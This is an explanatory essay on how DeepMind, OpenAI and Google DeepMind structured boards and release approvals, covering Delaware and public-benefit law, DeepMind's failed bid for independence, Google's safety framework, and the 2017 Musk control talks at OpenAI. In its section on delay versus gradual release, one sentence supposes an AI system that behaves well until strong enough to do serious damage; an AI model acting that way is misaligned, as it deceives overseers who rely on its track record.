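# Who Sits on the Boards of Mission-Driven AI Labs: Safety, Commercialisation and Control

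## What a board controls, and what AI founders disagreed about

A board of directors has legal authority over an organisation and can appoint and dismiss its chief executive. At most technology start-ups, the directors are founders and investors who broadly share the aim of building a valuable company. The founders of DeepMind (a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude, which former OpenAI employees set up in 2021) set out instead to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe or widely beneficial. They also needed a great deal of money. Each group gave, or tried to give, board seats or appointment powers to people who disagreed about how dangerous the technology is and how fast to release it.

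Founders including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk created OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They thought that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement", according to the January 2026 court order in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that Musk brought against his former colleagues. By 2017 they worried that AGI would take more capital than donors could supply. How a board handles a conflict between its mission and its need for capital depends heavily on rules that have nothing to do with AI.

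### Powers and votes

Most American start-ups incorporate in Delaware (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*), so Delaware law governs them. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a corporation's business runs "by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, the board directs the executives, who run the business. It hires and fires senior managers, approves budgets and pay, and has a say in large strategic choices such as selling the company. The statute has no rule about releasing an AI model, so executives make that decision unless the board takes it up or the company's own rules assign it elsewhere.

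The law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees tell them. This is sensible, since part-time directors can't check everything. But it also gives a chief executive a good deal of influence over the people who can dismiss him, because much of what they know comes from him.

A board normally needs a majority of all its directors present, called a quorum, to hold a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides. On a seven-seat board, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can bind the company. The company's charter or bylaws can require a supermajority, which is a share of votes larger than a simple majority, or lower the quorum to as little as a third of the directors. The charter can also give some directors more votes than others. Directors can act by written consent without meeting, but only if all of them agree, so a single dissenter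 can force the others to hold a meeting but can't stop them from acting there.

The last director left on a board does not automatically gain the board's powers. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (2020), the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster considered a small defence company whose board had three seats. One director had left, and the other two disagreed over whether to revive the business. One of them resigned, and the remaining director, George Farley, then awarded himself 25 million shares and a salary of $150,000 a year. Laster ruled that Farley had no authority to do so, because the vacant seats still counted towards the quorum and he could not avoid that requirement by signing a written consent alone. The court left open the possibility of validating his acts afterwards.

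### Who chooses the directors

Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, a company's shareholders elect its directors at an annual meeting. Each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and the candidates with the most votes win. Holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director at any time, with or without a reason, but fellow directors cannot, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. A chief executive fired by the board can therefore remain a director.

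Founders can change this pattern in the charter. Delaware law lets them create a class of shares whose holders elect particular directors, and only those holders can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company, gets its power to elect directors from shares of this kind.

Board seats at start-ups also tend to go to the investors who provide the money. Fan and Nguyen describe a cloud-security firm in which one venture capital investor had put $36.1 million and held one of five board seats. When the firm ran short of cash, new investors put in money on terms that gave them 60% of the votes and control of the board, and the earlier investor's stake fell from 32% to 14%. AI labs need new funding every year or two, and each round reopens the question of who controls them.

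A nonprofit has no shareholders. Some nonprofits have members who elect the board, but in many charities the sitting directors choose their own successors. This can help a lab with a mission, because no investor can vote the board out for turning down a profitable product. But nobody else can vote the directors out either, even if they misjudge something or one group among them fills each vacancy with its friends. Fan and Nguyen similarly argue that OpenAI's early board had no clear lines of accountability to anyone outside. Where a nonprofit controls a company, as at OpenAI, these self-selected directors have the role that shareholders would normally have.

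### Directors' duties, and who can enforce them

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which means they must by law act with care and loyalty for the organisation and its purpose. That purpose depends on the organisation's legal form.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must promote its long-term value to shareholders. They may look after employees, customers or the public only where doing so serves that end. This still leaves room for caution, because a board could reasonably think that a disastrous product launch would ruin the company. But it could not knowingly give up shareholder value just because the world would be better off. Shareholders can sue directors who breach this duty.

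Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The law does not assign weights to these three. Anthropic is a PBC, and since October 2025 so is OpenAI's commercial company. Delaware created the form in 2013, but no court there had ruled on what it requires of directors until July 2026.

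A lawsuit over MPower, a PBC that lends to international students, settled some of this. MPower urgently needed cash, and two of its existing lenders offered it on terms that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Shareholders owning more than half the stock asked for a vote and did not get one. A committee of independent directors approved the deal, and some shareholders sued. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) dismissed the case in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*

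Cook's reasoning bears directly on AI labs. When an ordinary company sells control of itself, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that a PBC's directors do not have that single goal, because the statute requires them to balance three interests. Under the statute's safe harbour, a balancing decision satisfies the directors' duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and have not done something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook read that last phrase as a test for waste, which requires the company to have received essentially nothing for what it gave up. The shareholders had complained only that the committee should have looked harder for a better deal, which concerned just one of the three interests, money. They had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the other two.

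The lawyers Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that, under the ruling, a disinterested and informed PBC board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". A PBC board that held back a lucrative model on safety grounds would therefore have a strong defence against angry investors, as would a board that studied the risks and released the model anyway.

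Few people could bring such a challenge. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough where that is less than 2%. At a private company worth $100 billion, 2% comes to about $2 billion of stock; after a listing, a moderately rich individual could qualify. Members of the public cannot sue on the basis of the mission, since the statute says that directors owe them no duty on that account. Defending the public benefit in court therefore falls to investors, who also have a financial interest to consider. Even a willing investor would face the problem, raised by Fan and Nguyen, of how to measure progress towards "benefiting humanity".

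A nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. OpenAI used to tell its investors that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not them. The state attorney general is the main enforcer of that duty. In California, where Musk sued, trustees and others with a special interest in a charity can also go to court, and judges have let some donors do so. OpenAI argued that Musk, who had given it about $38 million, had no right to sue as a donor, particularly because his money had passed through intermediary funds. The judge in *Musk v. Altman* rejected OpenAI's motion and let the claim that it had betrayed its charitable purpose go to trial.

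The trial did not settle that claim, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the jury therefore never reached the question of whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its founding mission. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) described the verdict as rapid and unanimous. It is still unclear how far a court would go in holding an AI charity to its purpose at a donor's request. With the law this permissive, much depends on what the directors themselves believe.

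### Delay or gradual release

The founders of these labs tended to agree that AI could become powerful enough to do great harm, but they drew different conclusions from this.

One view is that labs should delay release, or set strict conditions on it, because of the worst that could happen. If an AI system could help someone make a weapon, or could act in ways its developers can't stop, the first serious failure might be irreversible. Testing before release helps, but testers mostly find the problems they thought to look for. Waiting a few months means losing some profit and some real benefits to users, but a catastrophe would do far more harm. On this view, whoever wants to release a system should therefore have to show that it is safe.

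People who take this position also worry about how a launch affects competitors, and there is some support for that concern. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* recounts that Google and others had made large advances in language models but kept them in the lab. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had more than 100 million users within two months. Fan and Nguyen credit it with setting off a race among AI companies. Somebody else might have started the race a little later, but OpenAI's release changed the conditions under which all the other labs had to decide.

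The opposing view is that developers learn about safety by releasing systems gradually. Ordinary users discover faults and abuses that no internal team would have imagined, and developers can address them while the systems are still too weak to do much damage. Governments and the public also get time to adjust, which they would not have if a lab worked in secret for years and then released something far stronger.

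Supporters of release also point to the cost of training. Fan and Nguyen cite estimates that the computing power for training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Revenue, and the investment it attracts, pays for work on the most capable models, where new dangers are likely to appear first. If cautious labs cannot afford that work, less cautious labs will do it without them. OpenAI's founders reasoned along these lines when they decided that AGI should not be left to Google.

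Much of the disagreement depends on whether small failures will come before large ones. If they do, each release is a fairly low-risk test for the next. But if a system can behave well until it is strong enough to do serious damage, a record of harmless launches is much weaker evidence of safety. Commercial funding complicates both positions, because it pays for safety research but also brings in investors, customers and employees with shares, who all lose something if the lab slows down.

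Few of the people involved fit neatly on one side. Sutskever, whom Axios described as deeply concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, appears to have favoured a for-profit affiliate in 2017, along with Altman and Brockman. Musk insisted that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", but in the same discussions proposed attaching it to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow". Not every dispute in an AI boardroom is about speed, either. A law firm's review, summarised by Fan and Nguyen, found that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused Altman's dismissal in November 2023, although early Axios coverage had attributed it to that disagreement.

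### Why seat people who disagree

The most obvious reason for a mixed board is to restrain a founder. During the 2017 talks, Brockman wrote in his private notes that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose", and added in brackets that "maybe we could overrule him". Whether colleagues can overrule a founder depends largely on who holds the votes. Directors are more likely to try if they don't owe the founder their job or wealth.

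A board can also reassure the people a lab wants to hire. Fan and Nguyen report that several researchers turned down offers worth multiples of what OpenAI paid because they wanted to build powerful AI that would benefit everyone. Pay at OpenAI could still be high, and Sutskever received more than $1.9 million in 2016. Brockman once told Musk that the "moral high ground" was OpenAI's biggest tool. Directors known for taking AI's risks seriously make a lab's claim to the moral high ground easier to believe.

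Some board seats come as a condition of funding, but a single seat may give a funder little power. To be able to block a decision, a funder needs a written veto or enough seats to win the vote. Hyde Park Venture Partners owned about 15% of FairX, a start-up building a futures exchange, and appointed one of its three directors. That director opposed selling the company to Coinbase, but the two co-founders outvoted him. MPower's two lenders had seven board appointments between them, and a contract that required both lenders' written consent before the company could issue shares, merge, or hire or fire managers.

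Labs also look for expertise. Directors rely heavily on what executives tell them, so a board with a member who understands AI safety or computer security can ask better questions about a reassuring report.

Fan and Nguyen criticise OpenAI's mixed board. They argue that frequent turnover and internal conflict weakened it, and that several of its directors came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often gives great weight to the distant future. They suspect that these commitments, along with some directors' ties to competitors, influenced the board's decisions. Their evidence is mainly the directors' affiliations, which cannot show why anyone voted as they did. But they have a point about the board's limited range, because a board can be split over how fast to release AI and still draw its cautious members from one small circle.

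It also matters whether the board's balance was planned. A deliberate balance is written into the rules, either by letting a class of shares elect certain directors or by setting qualifications for a seat in the charter, so it survives when a particular director leaves. Other boards become balanced by accident, as donors and specialists join at different times for separate reasons and the cautious and impatient directors end up about equal in number. If one of them then resigns over a conflict of interest or a new job, and the board picks its own members, the remaining directors choose the replacement, and whichever side is larger can choose one of its own.

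## DeepMind's attempts to gain an independent board inside Google

Before DeepMind became part of Google, its founders tried to plan a balance of power within the company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the laboratory in London in 2010, and Hassabis sold it to Google in 2014. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which summarises Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, he already understood by then that the AI race would go to whoever could afford to stay in it. The sale solved DeepMind's funding problem but gave Google control of whatever the laboratory built, so the founders attached conditions to the deal.

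### The conditions of the 2014 sale

Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology, according to a Guardian article. Hassabis said in interviews after the sale that Google had also agreed not to use DeepMind's work for military or intelligence purposes. The companies did not confirm the board when they announced the deal, and the public learned of it from a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Three years later, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board or whether it had officially met.

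The board may have been powerful on paper. Citing unnamed sources, The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that the board would control any AGI that DeepMind created. According to Futurism's account of the 1843 story, Hassabis and his original team would control the board. If that is right, the founders had obtained something close to a veto over Google. But the board would hardly have provided independent oversight, because nobody outside DeepMind could have overruled the founders.

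The board's remit was also narrow. Suleyman said in 2017 that it dealt with ethical questions about AGI, a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. DeepMind also faced a more immediate dispute over its access to "legally inappropriate" patient data from Britain's National Health Service, which New Scientist had revealed in 2016. A board focused on AGI had no obvious role in that dispute or in decisions about ordinary products.

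DeepMind let an outside panel review its health division, which expected criticism when it moved into medicine. In the University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies*, someone who worked on the review describes it as a way of getting a company to do more than the law requires. The panel closed after Google absorbed the health team.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board's one well-known meeting took place in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. There, DeepMind's leaders described the lab's plans to Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. By the end of the year both men were backing OpenAI, a new competitor. *Book review*, an essay on *The Infinity Machine*, quotes Mallaby's description of Hassabis's anger. Hassabis had invited the two men in good faith, and they had used what they heard "to double-cross him".

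This is largely Hassabis's side of the story. Mallaby spoke with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, though he also interviewed other people. Musk had reacted badly when Google's co-founder Larry Page told him it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. He might have distrusted Google's leadership enough to leave the meeting convinced that building a rival lab was the responsible thing to do.

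Either way, the board could not continue as it was, because DeepMind could hardly keep showing its plans to people who were funding a competitor. No second meeting is publicly known, but Suleyman was still speaking of the board as if it were active in 2017, so it is unclear when it stopped operating. DeepMind's recruitment problem was that outsiders who know enough about advanced AI to oversee a lab, and care enough to give up their time, are also the people most likely to start or fund another lab.

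OpenAI's arrival also damaged a larger plan. Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers into a single team, an idea sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. If only one team was going to build AGI, it mattered a great deal who controlled that team, and an ethics board was a sensible place to decide this. With OpenAI as a second team, even a perfect board at DeepMind could restrain only one of the two.

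### Negotiating for a separate structure

DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure. Most of what the public knows about these talks comes from Parmy Olson, who reported on them for The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 and later wrote *Supremacy*, a book about the rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI. According to the newspaper's podcast *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*, Google ended the talks in April 2021.

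DeepMind's proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021). The founders reasoned that AI this powerful "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* notes that Olson attributed this reasoning to unnamed people familiar with the plans.

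In a partial spin-out, DeepMind would have become a company with its own shares, some of which Google would have kept. DeepMind's independence would have depended on how many shares Google kept and what votes they carried. A nonprofit structure would have given DeepMind more independence. Google could have remained its funder and main customer, but would no longer have owned it or had a claim on its profits, and the directors would have owed their duty to DeepMind's purpose.

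Under either option, the power to remove directors would have mattered more than the number of seats each side held. If DeepMind, Google and outsiders had each held a third of the seats on a new board, the outsiders would have had the deciding votes whenever the other two disagreed. But DeepMind was an English company, and English law, like Delaware's, lets majority shareholders dismiss directors. If Google had kept its shares and their ordinary voting rights, it could have replaced the outsiders as soon as they made a decision it disliked. An independent board would therefore have required Google to give up rights it had already paid for.

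Google told DeepMind that the nonprofit idea made no sense given how much Google had invested. The objection was reasonable, because Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and, under the founders' plan, might have kept paying for research it could not direct or turn into products. Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, was an ordinary corporation whose directors had to promote value for shareholders. They could perhaps have defended a generous deal as a way to keep scarce researchers, but giving away control to protect humanity would have been much harder to justify.

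Independence also raised the question of who would supervise DeepMind. Google's executives answer to Alphabet's board and shareholders. DeepMind's founders wanted to avoid control by one company, but a board they had helped pick might have left them with a great deal of power, much as the reported 2014 arrangement did.

In March 2019, Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, announced a council of philosophers, engineers and policy experts to review the company's AI projects. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) reported that critics were attacking the council's membership the same day. Google scrapped the council in early April. The episode probably did little to persuade executives that outsiders should have binding votes over Google's most advanced research.

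DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over. Singh reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review the lab's work instead. The founders had begun in 2014 with a board that they reportedly controlled and that was supposed to restrain Google.

### Why Google could refuse

Google needed no vote or lawsuit to get this result, because it owned DeepMind's shares and any new structure needed its consent. It also funded DeepMind, which remained a Google subsidiary while the talks went on, so delay did Google little harm. The founders could argue or threaten to resign, but they could not take the company, its computers or its research with them.

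DeepMind's founders had been in a much stronger position before the sale. In early 2014 Google needed them and their investors to agree to sell, and they got promises in return. But those promises seem to have left Google with all the shares and their votes. A founder who believed Google had broken its word would have had to sue his own employer over an agreement the public had never seen.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Fortune (2023) reported that Alphabet had already moved DeepMind out of its "Other Bets", the businesses it expects to have less immediate effect, and into its corporate costs. DeepMind's researchers were soon working on Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Separating the lab after that would have meant breaking up the work on one of Google's core products.

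The founders did get the resources they had sold the company for. Axios points out that DeepMind has a parent company with plenty of cash, while OpenAI and Anthropic are still scrambling for money. It is quite possible that an independent DeepMind would have spent the following years looking for investors, and those investors would have wanted board seats.

### Who approves releases in 2026

Google's executives and internal committees now decide what Google DeepMind releases. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the Launch Review forum, a group inside Google DeepMind, approves model releases. A second body, the AGI Futures Council, consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term risks and benefits of AGI. The council therefore puts these issues before people with legal authority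 over the whole company, but its role is only advisory.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines levels of ability at which a model could, without safeguards, cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Staff test each new frontier model against these levels before its first outside release, except for some small, low-risk trials. If a model reaches one of the levels, they add safeguards and write a "safety case", an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" must then agree before the model is released.

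The framework does not name that function, which may well be the Launch Review forum. Its three-sentence governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, calls the section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. The reviewers have a lot of discretion. For instance, they may count it in a model's favour that competitors already offer an equally capable model with few safeguards, because releasing another probably adds little risk. That is logical for any single release, but if every lab reasoned this way, the least careful lab would set the standard for the rest.

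Google does not release everything at once, even under internal control. On 30 September 2026 the company said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now and restrict access to it, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes safety testing by independent organisations. These testers can find problems and embarrass the company, but Google still decides whether to release the model.

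The lab's leadership has become more closely tied to Google's. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Google did not appoint a new chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Although Hassabis has the title of chairman, he does not chair an independent board that could overrule Pichai.

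*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three anonymous DeepMind engineers who said the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Both accounts could be partly true, since researchers can be free to choose their projects and still have no say over how the company uses the results.

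Whatever Google promised in 2014 about military use did not prevent it from later making a deal with the Pentagon. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge, made in 2018, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of objecting internally.

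Some of the London staff have since sought leverage through a union. In May 2026 they began a campaign for recognition, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. In those talks, the two sides have already disagreed about which employees the union should represent.

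## How OpenAI filled its board, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI had no owner in 2015, so its founders could choose the board themselves, whereas DeepMind's founders had to ask Google for an independent one. Thirteen or perhaps fourteen people served as directors over the next eight years. One joined as part of a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and several appointments seem never to have been announced. By the autumn of 2023 six directors remained, and they could not agree on a seventh.

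### The five names in Altman's email

On 24 June 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk a plan for an AI lab. He suggested that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that required when it was unclear. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all". The exchange is in *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation of messages that OpenAI and the court in Musk's lawsuit made public. The Verge (2026) lists it as Exhibit 5 at the trial.

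The plan would have given five rich technologists, none of them an AI researcher, final say over how the first general AI was used. Altman proposed giving researchers shares in Y Combinator's start-ups so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. He also thought the person running the lab probably shouldn't sit on the governing board, though he later held both positions himself.

By 20 November Altman was proposing a smaller board of himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, an AI researcher then at Google. The three would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. A Delaware board already has authority over release decisions but can leave them to the executives, who under this rule would have needed the board's consent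 first. It is unclear whether the founders ever adopted the rule. Musk instead replied that he wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator and thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably work better.

*A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber pieced together from tax filings, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles, lists Musk and Altman as co-chairs and the only directors when OpenAI launched on 11 December. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz never joined. A year later the board had added Chris Clark, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and possibly Jonathan Levy, who may only have been its secretary and treasurer. It had not added the two elected outsiders.

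Greg Brockman's notes from a late 2017 conversation, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), suggest why the famous names stayed away. According to the notes, Musk complained that he had worked hard to win over Gates, who had not even stopped by the office, and that "dustin", presumably Moskovitz, had donated but did not turn up. Musk had not expected to supply 70% of the cash. So for its first year or so, OpenAI had a tiny board on which the main donor was also co-chair.

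### A seat that came with a grant

The first outsider joined the board in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely fund, recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy would get no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

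Open Philanthropy valued the board seat more than the research its grant would fund. Its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant depended on the partnership. Open Philanthropy expected that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence over the result than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

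Open Philanthropy also wrote publicly about its differences with OpenAI. OpenAI had emphasised spreading AI as widely as possible when it launched. Open Philanthropy thought this might be right, but that labs might instead need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected some in future, and it saw their "different starting assumptions and biases" as a reason to work together. This is an unusually explicit case of a lab seating someone likely to disagree with it.

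The disagreement was probably smaller than it looked from outside. Sutskever had told his colleagues in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He thought everyone should share the benefits, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

The conflicts of interest were harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI to be one of the two most important labs, and it was now sending Karnofsky to oversee an organisation where his housemates worked. Disclosing these ties let readers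 discount its judgement but did not make the oversight more independent. Open Philanthropy stopped publishing most such disclosures in August 2017, under its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, and took down most of the old ones, keeping a few that were already public knowledge or were important for understanding a grant.

The blogger Ben Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected to the deal itself. By his count the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, yet he doubted that the sum meant much to OpenAI. He concluded that OpenAI was really getting an endorsement of its claim to be a safety project. His conclusion fits the fact that OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the broader partnership.

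An anonymous commenter who said they had discussed the matter with Karnofsky gave a friendlier account in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. They wrote that Altman had treated the seat more as an invitation than a sale, and that Karnofsky had used it to get OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. They also wrote that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised money and set up its for-profit company sooner. The commenter admitted that it is hard to show what any one director changes, and gave no example of a decision that Karnofsky had altered.

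### Musk's terms for a for-profit company

In July 2017, a few months after the grant, Sutskever emailed Musk that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. That was far more than the $30 million grant or the $38 million that Musk gave. The next day, Brockman met Musk and reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. In August, OpenAI's software beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk told the others that it was time for the next step.

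The four men negotiated for about six weeks. Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and also worked for Musk, carried messages between them. On 28 August she sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They seemed willing to give him nearly full control for two or three years if he put in five to ten hours a week. In return they asked for a way to overrule him in extreme cases, and for an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk answered seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

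The talks continued anyway. According to a 4 September message between Brockman and Zilis, Musk was fairly fixed on owning 50% to 60% of the new company. His first figure may have been higher, since the German broadcaster DW reported that Altman testified Musk had once suggested 90%.

On 13 September Musk set out his terms for the board. Ordinary shareholders would elect three directors, who in practice would be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Investors in the first outside round, in which Musk would hold a large majority, would appoint four. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16, with seats for new investors and for independent directors, by which he meant people with no tie to an investor. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, the least he felt comfortable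 with. He thought that if everyone else they had invited was truly against him and his co-founders, "we should probably lose".

The weak point was the procedure for adding directors. Musk wanted all but one of the existing directors to approve each new member, so any two directors on a board of seven could block an appointment. His four appointees could have kept the board at seven, and themselves in the majority, for as long as he wished. The other three could also have blocked new directors, but that would have left him in control. Musk said he was "super tired" when he wrote this, and he may not have thought it through. Still, his email set no deadline for giving up the majority.

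Musk also insisted on being chief executive. Brockman recalled in court that Musk at first seemed open to Altman taking the post, but in the end "said people needed to know he was in charge" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation to become the new OpenAI, according to a blog post by OpenAI (2024).

### Sutskever and Brockman object

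Five days later Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They had been close to signing, but now believed the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Although Musk had told them he did not want that control, his behaviour in the negotiation had persuaded them that he did. For example, he had said that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge.

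Musk had apparently argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They did not think this power would last, because once the company was actually on track to build AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, and a resignation would change little. They reminded Musk that he feared Demis Hassabis could use DeepMind to create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared this fear, and thought it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead.

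In the same email, they were nearly as critical of Altman, writing that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the talks. They said they did not understand why he too cared so much about becoming chief executive, that his stated reasons had changed, and that they wondered whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had influenced their own decisions, and that they had been ready to ignore the question of long-term control while Altman stood his ground. So the three men who resisted Musk had interests of their own. In a 2017 journal entry later shown to the jury, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth nearly $30 billion.

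Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Two days later, Zilis reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and wanted ten days away to think. Her note is also one of the few records of Karnofsky's part in the dispute. She wrote that the move towards a for-profit company had "irked" him, and that he had raised the possibility of a larger donation if OpenAI remained a nonprofit.

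In early October Musk asked for two more seats on the nonprofit's board, along with promises that Brockman and Sutskever would stay for a time and would not recruit OpenAI's staff after leaving. His donations gave him no extra votes, and more seats were the obvious way to get them. Brockman and Sutskever never agreed. By November they and Altman were privately discussing whether to remove Musk from the board, though they did not do so. Brockman wrote in his notes that "the true answer is that we want him out", but also that Sutskever thought it would be morally wrong to expel him.

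### The two accounts at trial

At the 2026 trial, both sides relied largely on these messages. Musk said that new investors would have diluted his majority, as they had at Tesla, where he started with most of the shares and now holds around 15%. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reported OpenAI's answer that Musk had given no assurance he would ever give up control of the board. Altman testified that Musk spoke of temporary control but would not sign a contract saying so. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that when the co-founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said that perhaps he should pass it to his children.

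Musk told the jury that his colleagues had gone back on terms they had accepted, and that they really wanted a company in which they owned as much as possible, Bloomberg reported in *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He acknowledged that he had known about the for-profit talks. But he testified that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, Reuters reported in *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers denied that anyone had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever.

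The emails mostly support OpenAI on the question of control. Musk described his majority as temporary, and his colleagues came close to accepting it, but nothing he proposed would have forced him to give it up.

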